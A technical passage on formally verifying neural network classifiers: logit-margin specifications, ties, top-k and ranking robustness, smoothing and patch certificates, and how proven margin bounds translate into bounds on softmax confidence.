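A negative lower bound on the margin does not by itself prove or disprove robustness. For the example network, separate intervals gave a bound of −5 for a margin that never drops below 1. Song and colleagues therefore report "unknown" when the bound is negative, and a complete verifier goes on to split the problem. Li and colleagues call robustness violated whenever the smallest margin is not positive, which is correct because their definition uses the exact minimum rather than a lower bound.

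If a verifier proves a negative upper bound on m_j over a region, it has disproved robustness, because class j has a larger logit than y at every input in the region and any of those inputs is a counterexample. This can't happen on the full region when y is the predicted class at x, because x is in the region and has a positive margin. It can happen on a subregion created by branch-and-bound, or on the full region if y is the correct label and the network misclassifies x.

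More often, a verifier refutes robustness with a single counterexample, which an attack algorithm can supply without computing any bounds.

### Ties

When the smallest margin is exactly 0, the specification holds only if its inequality allows equality. Suppose the input range of the example network grows to [−2, 2]. At x = 2 the logits are 8, 8 and 6, so classes 1 and 2 tie. The strict condition m_2 > 0 fails, but m_2 ≥ 0 holds. Song et al., Li et al. and Troxell et al. use the strict version, while Gowal et al. use ≥ and so accept ties.

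A positive lower bound proves both versions, so the distinction matters only at 0. Writing the counterexample instead swaps strict and non-strict inequalities. A tie violates m_j > 0, so the condition in the file must be z_j ≥ z_y, whereas for m_j ≥ 0 it must be z_j > z_y. Linear and mixed-integer solvers work with constraints that include their boundary, so they can use z_j ≥ z_y directly. To accept ties, one can use z_j ≥ z_y + δ with a small positive δ, but this also accepts inputs at which the rival wins by less than δ.

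The formula for Wong and Kolter's certificate requires all K bounds to be at least 0, but the text beside it requires them to be greater than 0. One of the bounds compares y with itself and is always 0, so a strict test on all K would never succeed. To exclude ties, the strict test must cover only the K − 1 rivals.

In practice, numerical tolerance causes more trouble than exact ties. When Troxell and colleagues set ε to 0.999 times the exact robustness radius, several verifiers reported counterexamples although the networks were robust. They attributed many of these errors mainly to tolerance limits.

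### The cost of more classes

The number of margins grows in proportion to the number of classes. The table compares a ten-class problem such as CIFAR-10 with a thousand-class one such as ImageNet. It assumes 512 neurons in the last hidden layer, as in the largest network Gowal and colleagues used for small images, and a solver time limit of ten minutes per rival class.

| | K = 10 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
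| Margins to bound | 9 | 999 |
| Nonzero entries in the specification matrix | 18 | 1,998 |
| Weights in the folded last layer | 4,608 | 511,488 |
| Longest possible solver time for one input | 1.5 hours | 6.9 days |

The increase hardly matters for interval arithmetic. The bounds on the hidden layers do not depend on the rival, so the verifier computes them once, and only the last step grows. Half a million weights is small compared with the rest of a large image classifier. Methods that work backwards from the output, like Wong and Kolter's, carry one set of coefficients per rival through the whole network, so that part of the work grows 111-fold. These methods can also reuse the same hidden-layer bounds for every rival, and the hidden layers usually contain far more neurons than there are margins to check.

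Extra classes can add a lot of computation in a complete search, since every rival may need its own search. Even there, the network matters more. Zhou and colleagues point out that an exact method may face 2^U cases when the signs of U neurons are undecided. Seven more undecided neurons multiply the worst case by 128, whereas going from 10 to 1,000 classes multiplies it by 111. A verifier can also avoid most of the searches by computing quick bounds first and keeping only the rivals whose lower bound is not positive. How many remain depends on the image and the network. For a picture of a dog, dozens of other breeds may score close behind the correct one.

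The minimum layer replaces the 999 searches with a single one, but it does not cut the work by a factor of 999. The single search can finish with a piece of the input region only after ruling out every rival class there, so it may have to keep splitting a piece because of one rival when the others have already been ruled out. Separate searches can choose splits that suit each rival, but they repeat some of the work.

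In 2018, Gowal and colleagues tested all 1,000 ImageNet classes, using images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels and ε = 1/255. Their network had 8 million parameters and 1.8 million hidden units. It classified about 16% of the unperturbed validation images correctly, and interval bounds certified the correct class for 6.13%. Always predicting the same class would have given 0.1% accuracy. They used only interval bounds because a complete solver was too slow for this network. Their ten-class networks were much smaller, with at most 230,000 hidden units, so the results do not separate the effect of the extra classes from that of the larger network.

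## Extending the comparisons to top-k sets and rankings

Many classifiers return more than one class. An app that identifies products from photos may show its five best guesses, and researchers often score image classifiers by top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right label is among the five classes with the largest logits. Because softmax preserves the whole ranking of the logits, a verifier can drop softmax for these outputs as well.

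Robustness for a list of classes can mean that the list keeps the same members, keeps them in the same order, or keeps only one particular label. A looser property lets the length of the list vary. All of these can be expressed as comparisons between pairs of logits, but the comparisons combine in different ways, and some combinations are much harder to verify than others.

### The same members or the same order

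The top-k set at an input x contains the k classes with the largest logits. It stays the same throughout a region if, at every input x′ in the region,

z_i(x′) > z_j(x′) for every class i in the set and every class j outside it.

With k members and K − k outsiders, this makes k(K − k) comparisons. For k = 1 they are the K − 1 margins of argmax robustness. Afzal, Akshay and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, reach the same count by describing a counterexample: the set has changed at x′ if and only if some outsider beats some member there. (Their printed formula also compares members with each other, and for k of 2 or more almost every input would then count as a counterexample. Their count and their proof use only the comparisons with outsiders.)

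Keeping the order as well is a stronger requirement, yet it takes fewer comparisons. Paniagua, Grainger and Wu (2023), in *QuadAttacK*, give an example with five classes in which classes 2, 3 and 1 should come first, in that order. Four conditions are enough:

z_2 − z_3 > 0, z_3 − z_1 > 0, z_1 − z_4 > 0 and z_1 − z_5 > 0.

They were designing attacks, so they needed one input at which all four conditions hold, whereas a verifier has to prove them for every input in the region. The conditions form a specification matrix like the one for argmax robustness. A ranked list of k classes out of K needs k − 1 comparisons between neighbours in the list and K − k between its last member and the classes outside it, or K − 1 in all. The other comparisons that the ranking implies follow by addition. For example, z_2 − z_4 is the sum of the first three differences above, so it must be positive too.

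This shortcut doesn't work when only the set has to stay the same. Its members may change order, so the one with the smallest logit can differ from input to input, and each member must be compared with every class outside the set. For K = 1,000 and k = 5, verifying the set takes 4,975 comparisons, while verifying the ordered list takes 999.

Requiring fewer comparisons doesn't make the ordered list easier to certify. If the order stays fixed throughout a region, so does the set, but the set can stay fixed while two of its members swap places. In both cases, a single failed comparison is a counterexample, so verifiers can use the same "or" format as for argmax robustness.

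### One label in the top k

Suppose only one label y has to stay in the top k. It drops out only if at least k rivals beat it at the same input. If we sort the margins of y from smallest to largest, y is in the top k exactly when the k-th smallest margin is positive, counting ties against y.

A verifier can start by bounding each margin separately. If fewer than k rivals have a margin whose lower bound is zero or negative, y always stays in the top k. This check is sound, but it can fail when the property holds, because the rivals it counts may never beat y at the same time.

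A small change to the three-class example network shows this. If we lower the constant in z_1 from 2 to 0.5, the margins of class 1 become

m_2 = 0.5 − h_1 and m_3 = 0.5 − h_2.

For x between −1 and 1, each margin ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. Class 2 scores higher than class 1 when x is above 0.5, and class 3 does when x is below −0.5. Bounding the margins separately therefore proves only that class 1 is in the top 3, which is trivial with three classes. But h_1 and h_2 are never positive together, so at least one margin is always 0.5 and class 1 is always in the top 2. The separate bounds are already exact, so they cannot be tightened to prove this.

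One solution is to prove, for every group of k rivals, that they never all beat y at once, but with 1,000 classes and k = 5 there are about 8.2 trillion groups. Adding margins takes less computation. If two rivals both beat class 1, then m_2 + m_3 is negative. In the example this sum is 1 − |x|, which is never negative, and this can be proved with Ehlers's triangles without splitting. The sum can also be negative when only one rival beats class 1, but by a lot, so this test is again sufficient but not necessary.

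Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, apply similar reasoning to an ensemble whose networks each take a separate part of the input and cast one vote. An attacker who changes one input feature can change at most one vote. Moving a vote from y to a rival reduces y's lead over that rival by 2 and its lead over every other class by 1. Two rivals must overtake y to push it out of the top 2, so the certificate covers every pair of rivals. For larger k, they prove that a greedy attack, which repeatedly moves a vote from y to the class currently in place k + 1, is optimal. Counting the votes this attack can move before y drops out therefore gives an exact worst-case certificate without listing groups of rivals.

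### Relaxed top-k robustness

*Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) showed that top-2 robustness is not necessarily easier to achieve than argmax robustness. If the allowed perturbation is too small for the second class to overtake the first but large enough for the third to overtake the second, the predicted class is robust but the top-2 set is not. Top-2 accuracy, by contrast, is never lower than ordinary accuracy, because the label with the largest logit is always in the top 2.

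The original three-class example network behaves in this way. Class 1 wins by at least 1 everywhere between −1 and 1, but

z_2 − z_3 = h_1 − h_2 = x.

The top-2 set is {1, 2} for positive x and {1, 3} for negative x. At x = 0.1 the logits are 2.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and at x = −0.1 they are 2.3, 0.3 and 0.4.

An input can also be top-2 robust without being argmax robust, so neither property implies the other. Afzal and colleagues show an image of a handwritten 4 that the network classifies as a 9 after a small perturbation. They report that the image is still top-2 robust, with 4 and 9 as the two leading classes.

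Leino and Fredrikson therefore defined relaxed top-k robustness, which holds if, for every x′ in the region, there is some j from 1 to k for which x′ and x have the same top-j set. Argmax robustness is the case k = 1, and raising k never makes the property harder to satisfy. The example network has relaxed top-2 robustness because its top-1 set is the same throughout the region.

This definition is weaker than it first appears because j may depend on x′. Take the modified network with the constant 0.5, and let x = 0.2 and the region run from −0.4 to 0.8. The classes rank 1, 2, 3 at x. They rank 1, 3, 2 at −0.3 and 2, 1, 3 at 0.7. The network satisfies the definition because the predicted class is the same as at x below 0.5, and the top-2 set is the same from 0.5 upwards. Yet both change somewhere in the region, so a user has no single set to rely on. Leino and Fredrikson's certificate avoids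 this problem by proving that one fixed j works for the whole region, which is more than their definition requires.

The definition is also awkward for verifiers. A counterexample must change every set from the top-1 to the top-k at the same input. Each change is an "or" over j(K − j) comparisons, so the full condition is an "and" of "or" conditions. For K = 1,000 and k = 5 it has 14,945 entries, although many repeat the same comparison. Afzal and colleagues move the extra logic into layers added to the network because, they say, most leading verifiers are optimised for a plain "and" or a plain "or". Proving the property for a fixed j is simpler. The verifier tries each top-j set in turn and can stop at the first success.

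| Property | Different comparisons | K = 1,000, k = 5 | What a counterexample needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same top-k set | k(K − k) | 4,975 | One outsider beats one member |
| Same ordered top-k list | K − 1 | 999 | One comparison fails |
| Label y stays in the top k | K − 1 | 999 | k rivals beat y at the same input |
| Relaxed top-k | k(K − k) + k(k − 1)/2 | 4,985 | Every top-j set up to j = k changes at the same input |

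### Certifying relaxed robustness from the logits

Leino and Fredrikson's certificate works directly on the logits. For a member i and an outsider l of the top-j set, let L_il be a bound on how fast z_i − z_l can change as the input moves. They compute

z_i(x) − z_l(x) − L_il ε

for every such pair and take the smallest result. If it is positive, the top-j set is fixed. They repeat this for each j up to k and keep the best value.

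In the original example network at x = 0.1, with ε = 0.2, every L_il is 1. For j = 1 the smallest result is 1.9 − 0.2 = 1.7, so the check certifies class 1. For j = 2 it is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, because class 3 is close behind class 2. The best value is 1.7, so the network passes.

They added an extra output to the network that wins whenever the best value is negative, so the classifier abstains on inputs it can't certify. They also trained the networks with this output. They computed the bounds L_il by multiplying bounds for the separate layers, which is fast but can be loose, so some of the rejected inputs may be robust.

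On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the standard version of the method certified the correct class for 28.1% of test images at ε = 0.141. With relaxed top-5 robustness, the correct label was in a certified set for 36.0%. On EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images with ten types of land use, relaxed top-3 robustness raised the share from 74.9% to 90.8%.

Part of this gain comes from easier scoring. When several top-j sets were robust, Leino and Fredrikson counted the largest, which is the most likely to include the correct label. Without perturbation, the CIFAR-100 networks scored 47.3% on top-1 accuracy and 70.6% on top-5 accuracy. The certified share was 59% of the unperturbed accuracy for the standard network but 51% for the relaxed one. There is some evidence that the looser training goal also helps by itself, since the relaxed network gave a top-1 certificate to 5% of the CIFAR-100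 images that the standard network had rejected.

The EuroSAT results also show why someone might accept the weaker guarantee. Each EuroSAT image has one label, but an image labelled "highway" may show a road through fields. The standard network rejected 39% of the highway images, and the relaxed network certified 72% of those, often with a set such as "highway" and "annual crop".

### Affinity sets

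Relaxed robustness allows any classes to share a certified set, including ones that nobody would want to confuse. Leino and Fredrikson's second property, affinity robustness, restricts this to groups of classes, called affinity sets, within which the user considers confusion acceptable. At every x′ there must be some j for which the top-j set is the same as at x and fits inside one of these affinity sets. If every affinity set has only one class, this is the same as argmax robustness.

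Afzal and colleagues illustrate affinity robustness with digits. Their groups include {1, 7, 9} and {4, 8}. An image of a 7 with a robust top-2 set of {7, 9} has affinity robustness. The 4 that could turn into a 9 lacks it, even though its top-2 set is robust, because no group contains both 4 and 9. Checking the groups adds little work because the top-j sets at x are known before verification starts. The verifier discards each j whose set fits in no group, then checks the rest as it would for relaxed robustness.

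For EuroSAT, Leino and Fredrikson let every class share a set with "highway" and "river", which raised the certified share from 74.9% to 79.8%. Also letting the two crop classes share a set raised it to 81.9%, so a few plausible confusions account for almost half of the improvement from relaxed top-3 robustness. On CIFAR-100, they used the dataset's own 20 groups of five related classes and certified 32.3%. Even without these groups, 78% of the certified sets from the relaxed top-5 network fell inside a single group.

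### Certificates for smoothed predictions

The earliest of these top-k certificates, from *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2019), uses a network's predictions on many noisy copies of an image rather than the logits from a single run. Each copy has Gaussian noise added to it, and the smoothed classifier returns the k classes that the network predicts most often. Because the noise blurs the effect of any small perturbation, each class's share of the predictions can change only gradually as the image changes, regardless of the network's internal structure.

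Their certificate concerns one label y. Let p_y be a lower bound on its share, σ the standard deviation of the noise and Φ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For each t from 1 to k, let P_t be an upper bound on the combined share of the t weakest among the k strongest rivals. They solve

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_y) − R/σ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(P_t) + R/σ) / t

for R and keep the largest solution. The left side is the lowest share that y can fall to after a perturbation of length R. On the right, the numerator is the highest combined share that the t rivals can reach, and the weakest of them has at most 1/t of it. Until the two sides meet, at least one of these rivals is still behind y.

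Considering rivals together gives a larger radius here too. Suppose y has a share of 0.4, two rivals have 0.3 each, σ is 0.5 and k is 2. The certified radius increases from 0.068 with t = 1 to 0.089 with t = 2, because the two rivals have to divide their combined share.

On ImageNet, Jia and colleagues certified that the correct label stayed in first place for 46.6% of test images, in the top 3 for 57.8% and in the top 5 for 62.8%. These figures are for perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. They used 100,000 noisy copies per image, and each certificate holds with at least 99.9% probability. The certificates apply only to the smoothed classifier, so the raw logits of the underlying network can still change order within the same radius.

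Leino and Fredrikson objected that this evaluation depends on the correct label, which nobody knows for a new image in deployment. Certifying that every member of the predicted top-k set stays in the top k would not require the label. This is the same as top-k set robustness, because the set can't change if all k members stay in it. Its drawback is that an input can fail even when its first-place class is stable, because other members of the set may change.

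### Certificates against patches

In *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) also certify that the correct label stays in the top k, but against a different attack. The attacker may change only the pixels inside one square patch, such as a sticker on a product. The defence makes many copies of the image, each showing only a narrow strip, and the network's classification of each copy counts as one vote. A patch can affect only the copies whose strips it overlaps.

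In their example, 17 copies give 9 votes to "panda", 4 to "dog" and 4 to "cat". A patch overlaps three of the copies that voted for "panda", leaving it with 6 safe votes. Earlier methods compare the classes in pairs. Either "dog" or "cat" could get all three votes and reach 7, so these methods count both as possibly overtaking "panda" and certify only that "panda" stays in the top 3. But the attacker has only three votes in total, and raising both rivals to 6 would take 2 + 2 = 4, so "panda" always stays in the top 2.

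This has the same structure as the margins 0.5 − h_1 and 0.5 − h_2, where each rival can win but the two can't win together. The new method, CostCert, finds the group of rivals that would need the fewest votes in total to draw level with the correct label. It certifies the label if that total exceeds the number of votes a patch can control, for every position of the patch. The calculation is quick because the attacker can't alter the safe votes, so sorting the classes by those votes is enough to find the group.

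The ImageNet results show how much the joint count helps. The table gives the percentage of images for which each method certified that the correct label stays in the top k under a patch covering 2% of the image. The pairwise method and CostCert used the same network and votes. PatchGuard, an older defence, also compares classes in pairs but discards some votes to limit the patch's effect.

| k | Pairwise bounds | PatchGuard | CostCert |
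|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.0 | 43.5 | 41.0 |
| 2 | 47.2 | 52.5 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 49.8 | 57.1 | 59.4 |
| 4 | 51.2 | 60.0 | 63.6 |
| 5 | 52.1 | 62.2 | 66.4 |

For k = 1, the attacker needs only one rival to win and can give it every vote, so the joint count has no advantage over pairwise bounds. The advantage grows to 14.3 percentage points at k = 5. With larger patches, the pairwise methods assign the attacker's votes to more rivals at once. With a 96-pixel-wide patch on a 224-by-224 image, both pairwise methods certify no images for k = 5, while CostCert still certifies some.

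Unlike the smoothing certificate, this one is deterministic, because the method classifies a fixed collection of masked copies instead of a random sample. But it too covers only the votes and gives no bound on the logits the network would produce for the whole image.

### Ranking documents

Search engines rank documents by score, and an attacker may try to promote a document by replacing some of its words. *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* (2022) defined certified top-K robustness for this setting, which requires that no allowed word substitution can move a document from below place K into the top K. Here K is the length of the protected list, not the number of classes. *RobustMask* (2025) uses a similar definition.

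This resembles top-k set robustness but can need far fewer comparisons. In an image classifier, one perturbation changes all the logits. But if a ranking model scores each document separately and the attacker edits only one, the other scores do not change. The edited document enters the top K only if it overtakes the document in place K, so one comparison is enough for each document outside the top K. Both works get their guarantees by randomising a document's words, the 2022 work by substitution and *RobustMask* by masking, so their certificates apply to smoothed scores.

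The 2022 paper leaves a guarantee on the order within the top K to future work, as Jia and colleagues had done for classifiers. If the attacker can edit only a document outside the top K and the model scores documents separately, keeping that document out also preserves the order. A separate guarantee is needed when the attacker can also edit documents inside the top K, or when one document's text affects the scores of others.

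## What the sign of a logit margin leaves open about confidence

The specifications so far, from a fixed class to a fixed ranking, all compare logits. Proving one establishes which logits are larger but not by how much, and confidence depends on the size of those differences.

### From margins to confidence

The form of softmax that uses only differences between logits gives the confidence directly in terms of the margins, since z_j − z_y is −m_j:

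p_y = 1 / (1 + the sum of exp(−m_j) over all rivals j).

If every margin is positive, each exp(−m_j) is less than 1. There are K − 1 of them, so the denominator is less than K and p_y is greater than 1/K. Argmax robustness does not guarantee a higher bound, because p_y approaches 1/K as all the margins approach zero.

If a classifier has ten classes and all nine margins are 0.01 throughout the region, its confidence is about 0.101. If all nine margins are 5, its confidence is about 0.943. A verifier that checks only the sign of the margins certifies the class in both cases. Positive margins guarantee less confidence as classes are added: above 0.5 for two classes, but only above 0.001 for a thousand.

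Inferring the class from the confidence is easier. If the confidence p_y in class y is above 0.5, the other classes share less than 0.5, so y has the largest logit. Proving that p_y stays above 0.5 therefore also proves argmax robustness.

Afzal and colleagues show how far confidence can fall while the predicted class stays the same. One CIFAR-10 network classified a picture as a ship with 96.17% confidence. After a perturbation of at most 16/255 per colour value, it still classified the picture as a ship, but with 22.21% confidence. For a picture of a horse, confidence fell from 97.72% to 27.85%. They report that both pictures are robust in the ordinary sense, so a certificate of robustness covers both the high-confidence and low-confidence predictions.

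### Changing the temperature

Temperature gives a general proof that the signs of the margins cannot determine confidence. If we divide all the logits by a positive number T, each margin m_j becomes m_j/T, which has the same sign. This is true at every input in the region, so every certificate survives, and so does every counterexample. The same holds for the top-k and ranking specifications. The confidence becomes

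p_y(T) = 1 / (1 + the sum of exp(−m_j/T) over all rivals j).

If all the margins at an input are positive, the confidence falls continuously as the temperature T rises. It approaches 1 as T shrinks towards 0, because every exponential approaches 0, and it approaches 1/K as T grows, because every exponential approaches 1. Exactly one temperature therefore produces each confidence between 1/K and 1.

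The three-class example network has margins of 2 − h_1 and 2 − h_2 for inputs between −1 and 1. Its confidence in class 1 is highest at x = 0 and lowest at x = −1 and x = 1.

| T | Smallest margin in the region | Confidence over the region |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | above 0.9999 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.665 to 0.787 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.367 to 0.379 |

At T = 10 the network is hardly more confident than a uniform guess among three classes, and at T = 0.1 it is almost certain. Its robustness is the same in every row. We could also build the temperature into the network by dividing the last layer's weights and constants by T. The three rows then describe three ordinary networks, and no number of yes-or-no robustness queries can tell them apart. (This assumes exact arithmetic. At T = 10^8 the three probabilities would all round to the same fp32 number.)

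Developers do change the temperature of trained classifiers. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) proposed this as a way to calibrate neural networks and called it temperature scaling. The developer chooses the temperature T that maximizes the likelihood of the correct labels on held-out examples. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the idea to 1958, when the statistician David Cox used the same parameter to test whether a two-class model's probabilities varied too much or too little.

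Mattei and Loureiro also proved that temperature scaling is the only linear correction guaranteed to preserve the predicted class. If a correction replaces the logits z with Wz + b and preserves the argmax for every z, it must multiply all the logits by the same positive number, and it may also add a common amount to each. The common amount doesn't affect the softmax output, so the correction changes the probabilities exactly as a temperature would.

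Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested language models on deciding whether to flag a text as unsafe. All six general-purpose models were overconfident. Fitting one temperature per model reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any decisions.

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) defends against attackers who can't inspect a classifier but can use its scores to search for adversarial examples. At every query, it multiplies the logits by a random positive number, for example one between 0.5 and 10, before reporting the scores. The three-class example network at x = 0 would always give class 1, but with a confidence anywhere from 0.576 to above 0.9999.

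On one CIFAR-10 network, this scaling reduced the success rate of a strong score-based attack from 100% to about 60%, with no loss of accuracy. The scaling never changes the predicted class, so all the adversarial examples remain. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that the defence has little effect on attackers who use only the predicted class, and that it provides no certified robustness.

Scale can also mislead people who measure robustness by attacking a network. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) points out that multiplying the logits by a positive constant leaves the adversarial examples unchanged but alters the cross-entropy loss, which many attacks use to choose their next step. If the scale is too large, the exponentials cause numerical problems and the attack can fail badly, making the network look more robust than it is. The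 paper's own attack follows differences between logits, so the scale doesn't affect it.

Even a numerical measure of robustness may contain no information about confidence. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, use networks whose logits have a known Lipschitz constant L, meaning that moving the input by a Euclidean distance d moves the logit vector by at most Ld. If M is the smallest margin at a correctly classified input, the class can't change within a distance of

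M / (√2 L).

Dividing the logits by T divides both M and L by T, so the radius stays the same. Chiron and colleagues took a network with L = 1 and varied only the scale of its logits. It went from underconfident to overconfident, with the lowest calibration error at a temperature of about 0.54, and none of its certified radii changed. (Constraining L during training is different, because it affects what the network learns and can therefore change its robustness.)

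### What the gap between the top two logits says

If the temperature is known, the sizes of the margins restrict the confidence, and all K − 1 margins together determine it exactly. Often only the smallest margin is available, which is the gap g between the largest logit and the runner-up.

The runner-up adds exp(−g) to the denominator. Each of the other K − 2 rivals has a margin of at least g, so it adds something between 0 and exp(−g). The whole sum is therefore at least exp(−g) and at most (K − 1)exp(−g), which gives

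1 / (1 + (K − 1)exp(−g)) ≤ p_y ≤ 1 / (1 + exp(−g)).

The confidence equals the lower bound when all the rivals tie. It approaches the upper bound when every rival except the runner-up has a very low logit. With two classes the bounds coincide, so the gap determines the confidence.

Solving for g gives two thresholds for any confidence level c. If the gap is below ln(c/(1 − c)), confidence is below c. If the gap is above ln((K − 1)c/(1 − c)), which depends on the number of classes K, confidence is above c. The table gives both thresholds at T = 1.

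| Confidence level | Ruled out below | Guaranteed above, K = 10 | Guaranteed above, K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.39 | 3.58 | 8.29 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 4.39 | 9.10 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 5.14 | 9.85 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 6.79 | 11.50 |

A gap between the two thresholds doesn't determine whether the confidence reaches the required level. With ten classes and a gap of 2.5, the confidence is 0.575 if all nine other classes tie, but it can be almost 0.924 if eight of them are far behind. The range between the thresholds is ln(K − 1) wide for K classes, which is about 2.2 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand. With a thousand classes, a gap of 3.58 is compatible with any confidence from about 3.5% to just under 97.3%. The lower figure requires all 999 other classes to tie for second place, which is unlikely in practice, but the gap alone doesn't rule it out.

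The bounds also limit the gap when the confidence is known. The original confidence of 96.17% on the ship picture puts the gap between 3.22 and 5.42. After the perturbation, the confidence was 22.21%, so the gap was at most 0.94. The perturbation therefore reduced the gap by at least 2.28, even though the class did not change.

A larger gap between the top two logits does not always mean higher confidence. In an example from *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), two inputs have confidences of 0.576 and 0.512 at T = 1, but 0.411 and 0.428 at T = 3. Three-class margins of 1 and 1 for the first input and 0.1 and 3 for the second reproduce these numbers. The second input has the smaller gap at both temperatures, but it has the higher confidence at T = 3 because its third class is much further behind. Changing the temperature can therefore change which input the classifier is more confident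 about, although it can't change the predicted class of either. This reversal is impossible with only two classes, as in Hu's moderation task, because each confidence then depends on a single margin.

### Certifying a number instead of a sign

A robustness verifier normally works with numerical margins but reports only a verdict. In *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022) describe the aim of complete verification as finding the sign of a minimum. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how branch-and-bound stops splitting a subproblem once the lower bound on its smallest margin is positive.

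The lower bounds from such a search can be much smaller than the true margins, because the verifier stops tightening them once they are positive. Suppose the lowest bound on any piece is 0.03, for a network with ten classes. That guarantees a confidence of only 0.103, even if the true smallest margin is 5.

Proving a useful lower bound on confidence requires showing that every margin exceeds some positive t instead of 0. For ten classes at temperature T = 1, proving that every margin exceeds 3.59 throughout the region also proves that the confidence stays above 80%. If the deployed classifier divides its logits by T and the verifier works on the logits before that division, the threshold must be multiplied by T, which makes it about 7.17 at T = 2.

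In the three-class example network, interval arithmetic on the folded margins proved that both are at least 1. This bound guarantees a confidence of 0.576 at T = 1, 0.356 at T = 10, and more than 0.9999 at T = 0.1. The guarantee at T = 1 is lower than the true minimum of 0.665 because it allows both margins to be 1 at the same input, whereas in this network one of them is always 2.

A bound on how far the logits can move also limits how far the confidence can fall. *Diagonalized Attention for Individualized Regression* (2026) proves a general lemma that if the gap at one point is δ and no logit changes by more than r, the gap stays at least δ − 2r, because the top logit can fall by r while a rival rises by r. For example, if a classifier with ten classes has a gap of 5 at the original input and no logit moves by more than 0.5, the gap is at least 4 throughout the region and the confidence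 is at least 0.858. Bounding the margins directly can again give a tighter bound.

All these guarantees are lower bounds on confidence. To show that a classifier never becomes too confident, a verifier needs upper bounds on the margins. In the example network, neither margin exceeds 2, so at T = 1 the confidence never exceeds 0.787. A robustness proof doesn't need upper bounds, because increasing a margin cannot change the predicted class.

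## How verifiers prove bounds on confidence

A classifier that reports its confidence to a person or another program may need a guarantee about the probability itself, for example that it stays above 80% throughout a region of inputs. The simplest method is to bound the margins and put those bounds into the confidence formula. A verifier can get tighter bounds by optimising over the softmax directly. Tools that accept only linear conditions can also prove confidence properties, but someone first has to rewrite the properties as comparisons between logits, which loses some precision.

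### Putting margin bounds into the formula

The confidence p_y rises whenever a margin rises and the others stay the same. Suppose a verifier has proved that each margin m_j lies between a_j and b_j throughout the region. Then

1 / (1 + the sum of exp(−a_j)) ≤ p_y ≤ 1 / (1 + the sum of exp(−b_j)).

Wei and colleagues start from these two bounds and note that the upper one matches a 2020 bound for certifying detectors of unfamiliar inputs. The verifier bounds the margins as usual, and converting the results into bounds on confidence takes only a few exponentials.

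The confidence bounds depend heavily on how the verifier bounded the margins. For the three-class example network, with x between −1 and 1, the folded margins gave a confidence between 0.576 and 0.787. Separate logit intervals gave margins between −5 and 8, so they only bounded the confidence between 0.003 and 0.9993.

The lower bound of 0.576 falls short of the true minimum, 0.665, because m_2 and m_3 are smallest at opposite ends of the region. Splitting the region at x = 0 removes this gap. On the right half, h_2 is 0, so m_3 is exactly 2 while m_2 ranges from 1 to 2. The lower bound becomes 1 / (1 + exp(−1) + exp(−2)) = 0.665, and the left half gives the same bound. Larger networks may need many more splits. With 1,000 classes, the formula adds up 999 worst cases, each of which could occur at a different input.

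### Putting softmax into the optimisation

Alternatively, the solver can evaluate all the margins at the same point. Wei and colleagues did this with convex optimisation, which can reliably minimise a convex function over a convex set because every local minimum is also a global one. Softmax is neither convex nor concave, so they derived a convex lower bound to minimise and a concave upper bound to maximise.

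They built these functions by breaking softmax into simpler steps in two different ways. The exponential-reciprocal form first computes

q = 1 + the sum of exp(−m_j)

and then takes p_y = 1/q. A lower bound on p_y needs an upper bound on q. The exponential curve bends upwards, so a straight line between two of its points, called a chord, lies above the curve between them. Replacing each exponential by its chord gives an upper bound on q that is linear in the margins, and its reciprocal is a convex lower bound on p_y.

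In the example network, −m_2 equals h_1 − 2 and lies between −2 and −1. Over that range the chord of the exponential is 0.1353 + 0.2325h_1. The chord for the other rival is the same with h_2 in place of h_1, so

q ≤ 1.2707 + 0.2325(h_1 + h_2).

With Ehlers's triangles, the verifier proves that h_1 + h_2 is at most 1, so q is at most 1.5032 and p_1 is at least 0.665. This is the true minimum of p_1, and finding it requires no splitting. The chords add no error here because the worst inputs lie at their endpoints. Between the endpoints, a chord over an interval of width w exceeds the exponential by at most w² exp(−a_j)/8, so halving the interval cuts this bound to a quarter or less.

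The log-sum-exp form takes the logarithm first,

ln p_y = −ln(1 + the sum of exp(−m_j)),

and then applies the exponential function to get back to p_y. The right-hand side is already concave in the logits. For an upper bound on p_y, only the final exponential needs a chord. A lower bound needs chords inside the logarithm instead.

Wei and colleagues proved that their exponential-reciprocal bounds are at least as tight as the linear bounds from earlier work on transformers, and that the log-sum-exp upper bound is at least as tight as the exponential-reciprocal one. The log-sum-exp lower bound is also at least as tight for two classes, but with more classes either lower bound can be tighter. The table compares the bounds for two classes when the margin ranges from −2 to 2, with values taken at a margin of 0, where the true probability is 0.5. The constant bounds come from the formula at the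 start.

| Bounds on softmax | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| Linear | 0.206 | 0.912 |
| Exponential-reciprocal | 0.210 | 0.790 |
| Log-sum-exp | 0.324 | 0.665 |

The linear upper bound is worse here than the constant one. Wei and colleagues found the same in tests on artificial data, where the linear upper bound's average error was sometimes more than ten times the constant bound's.

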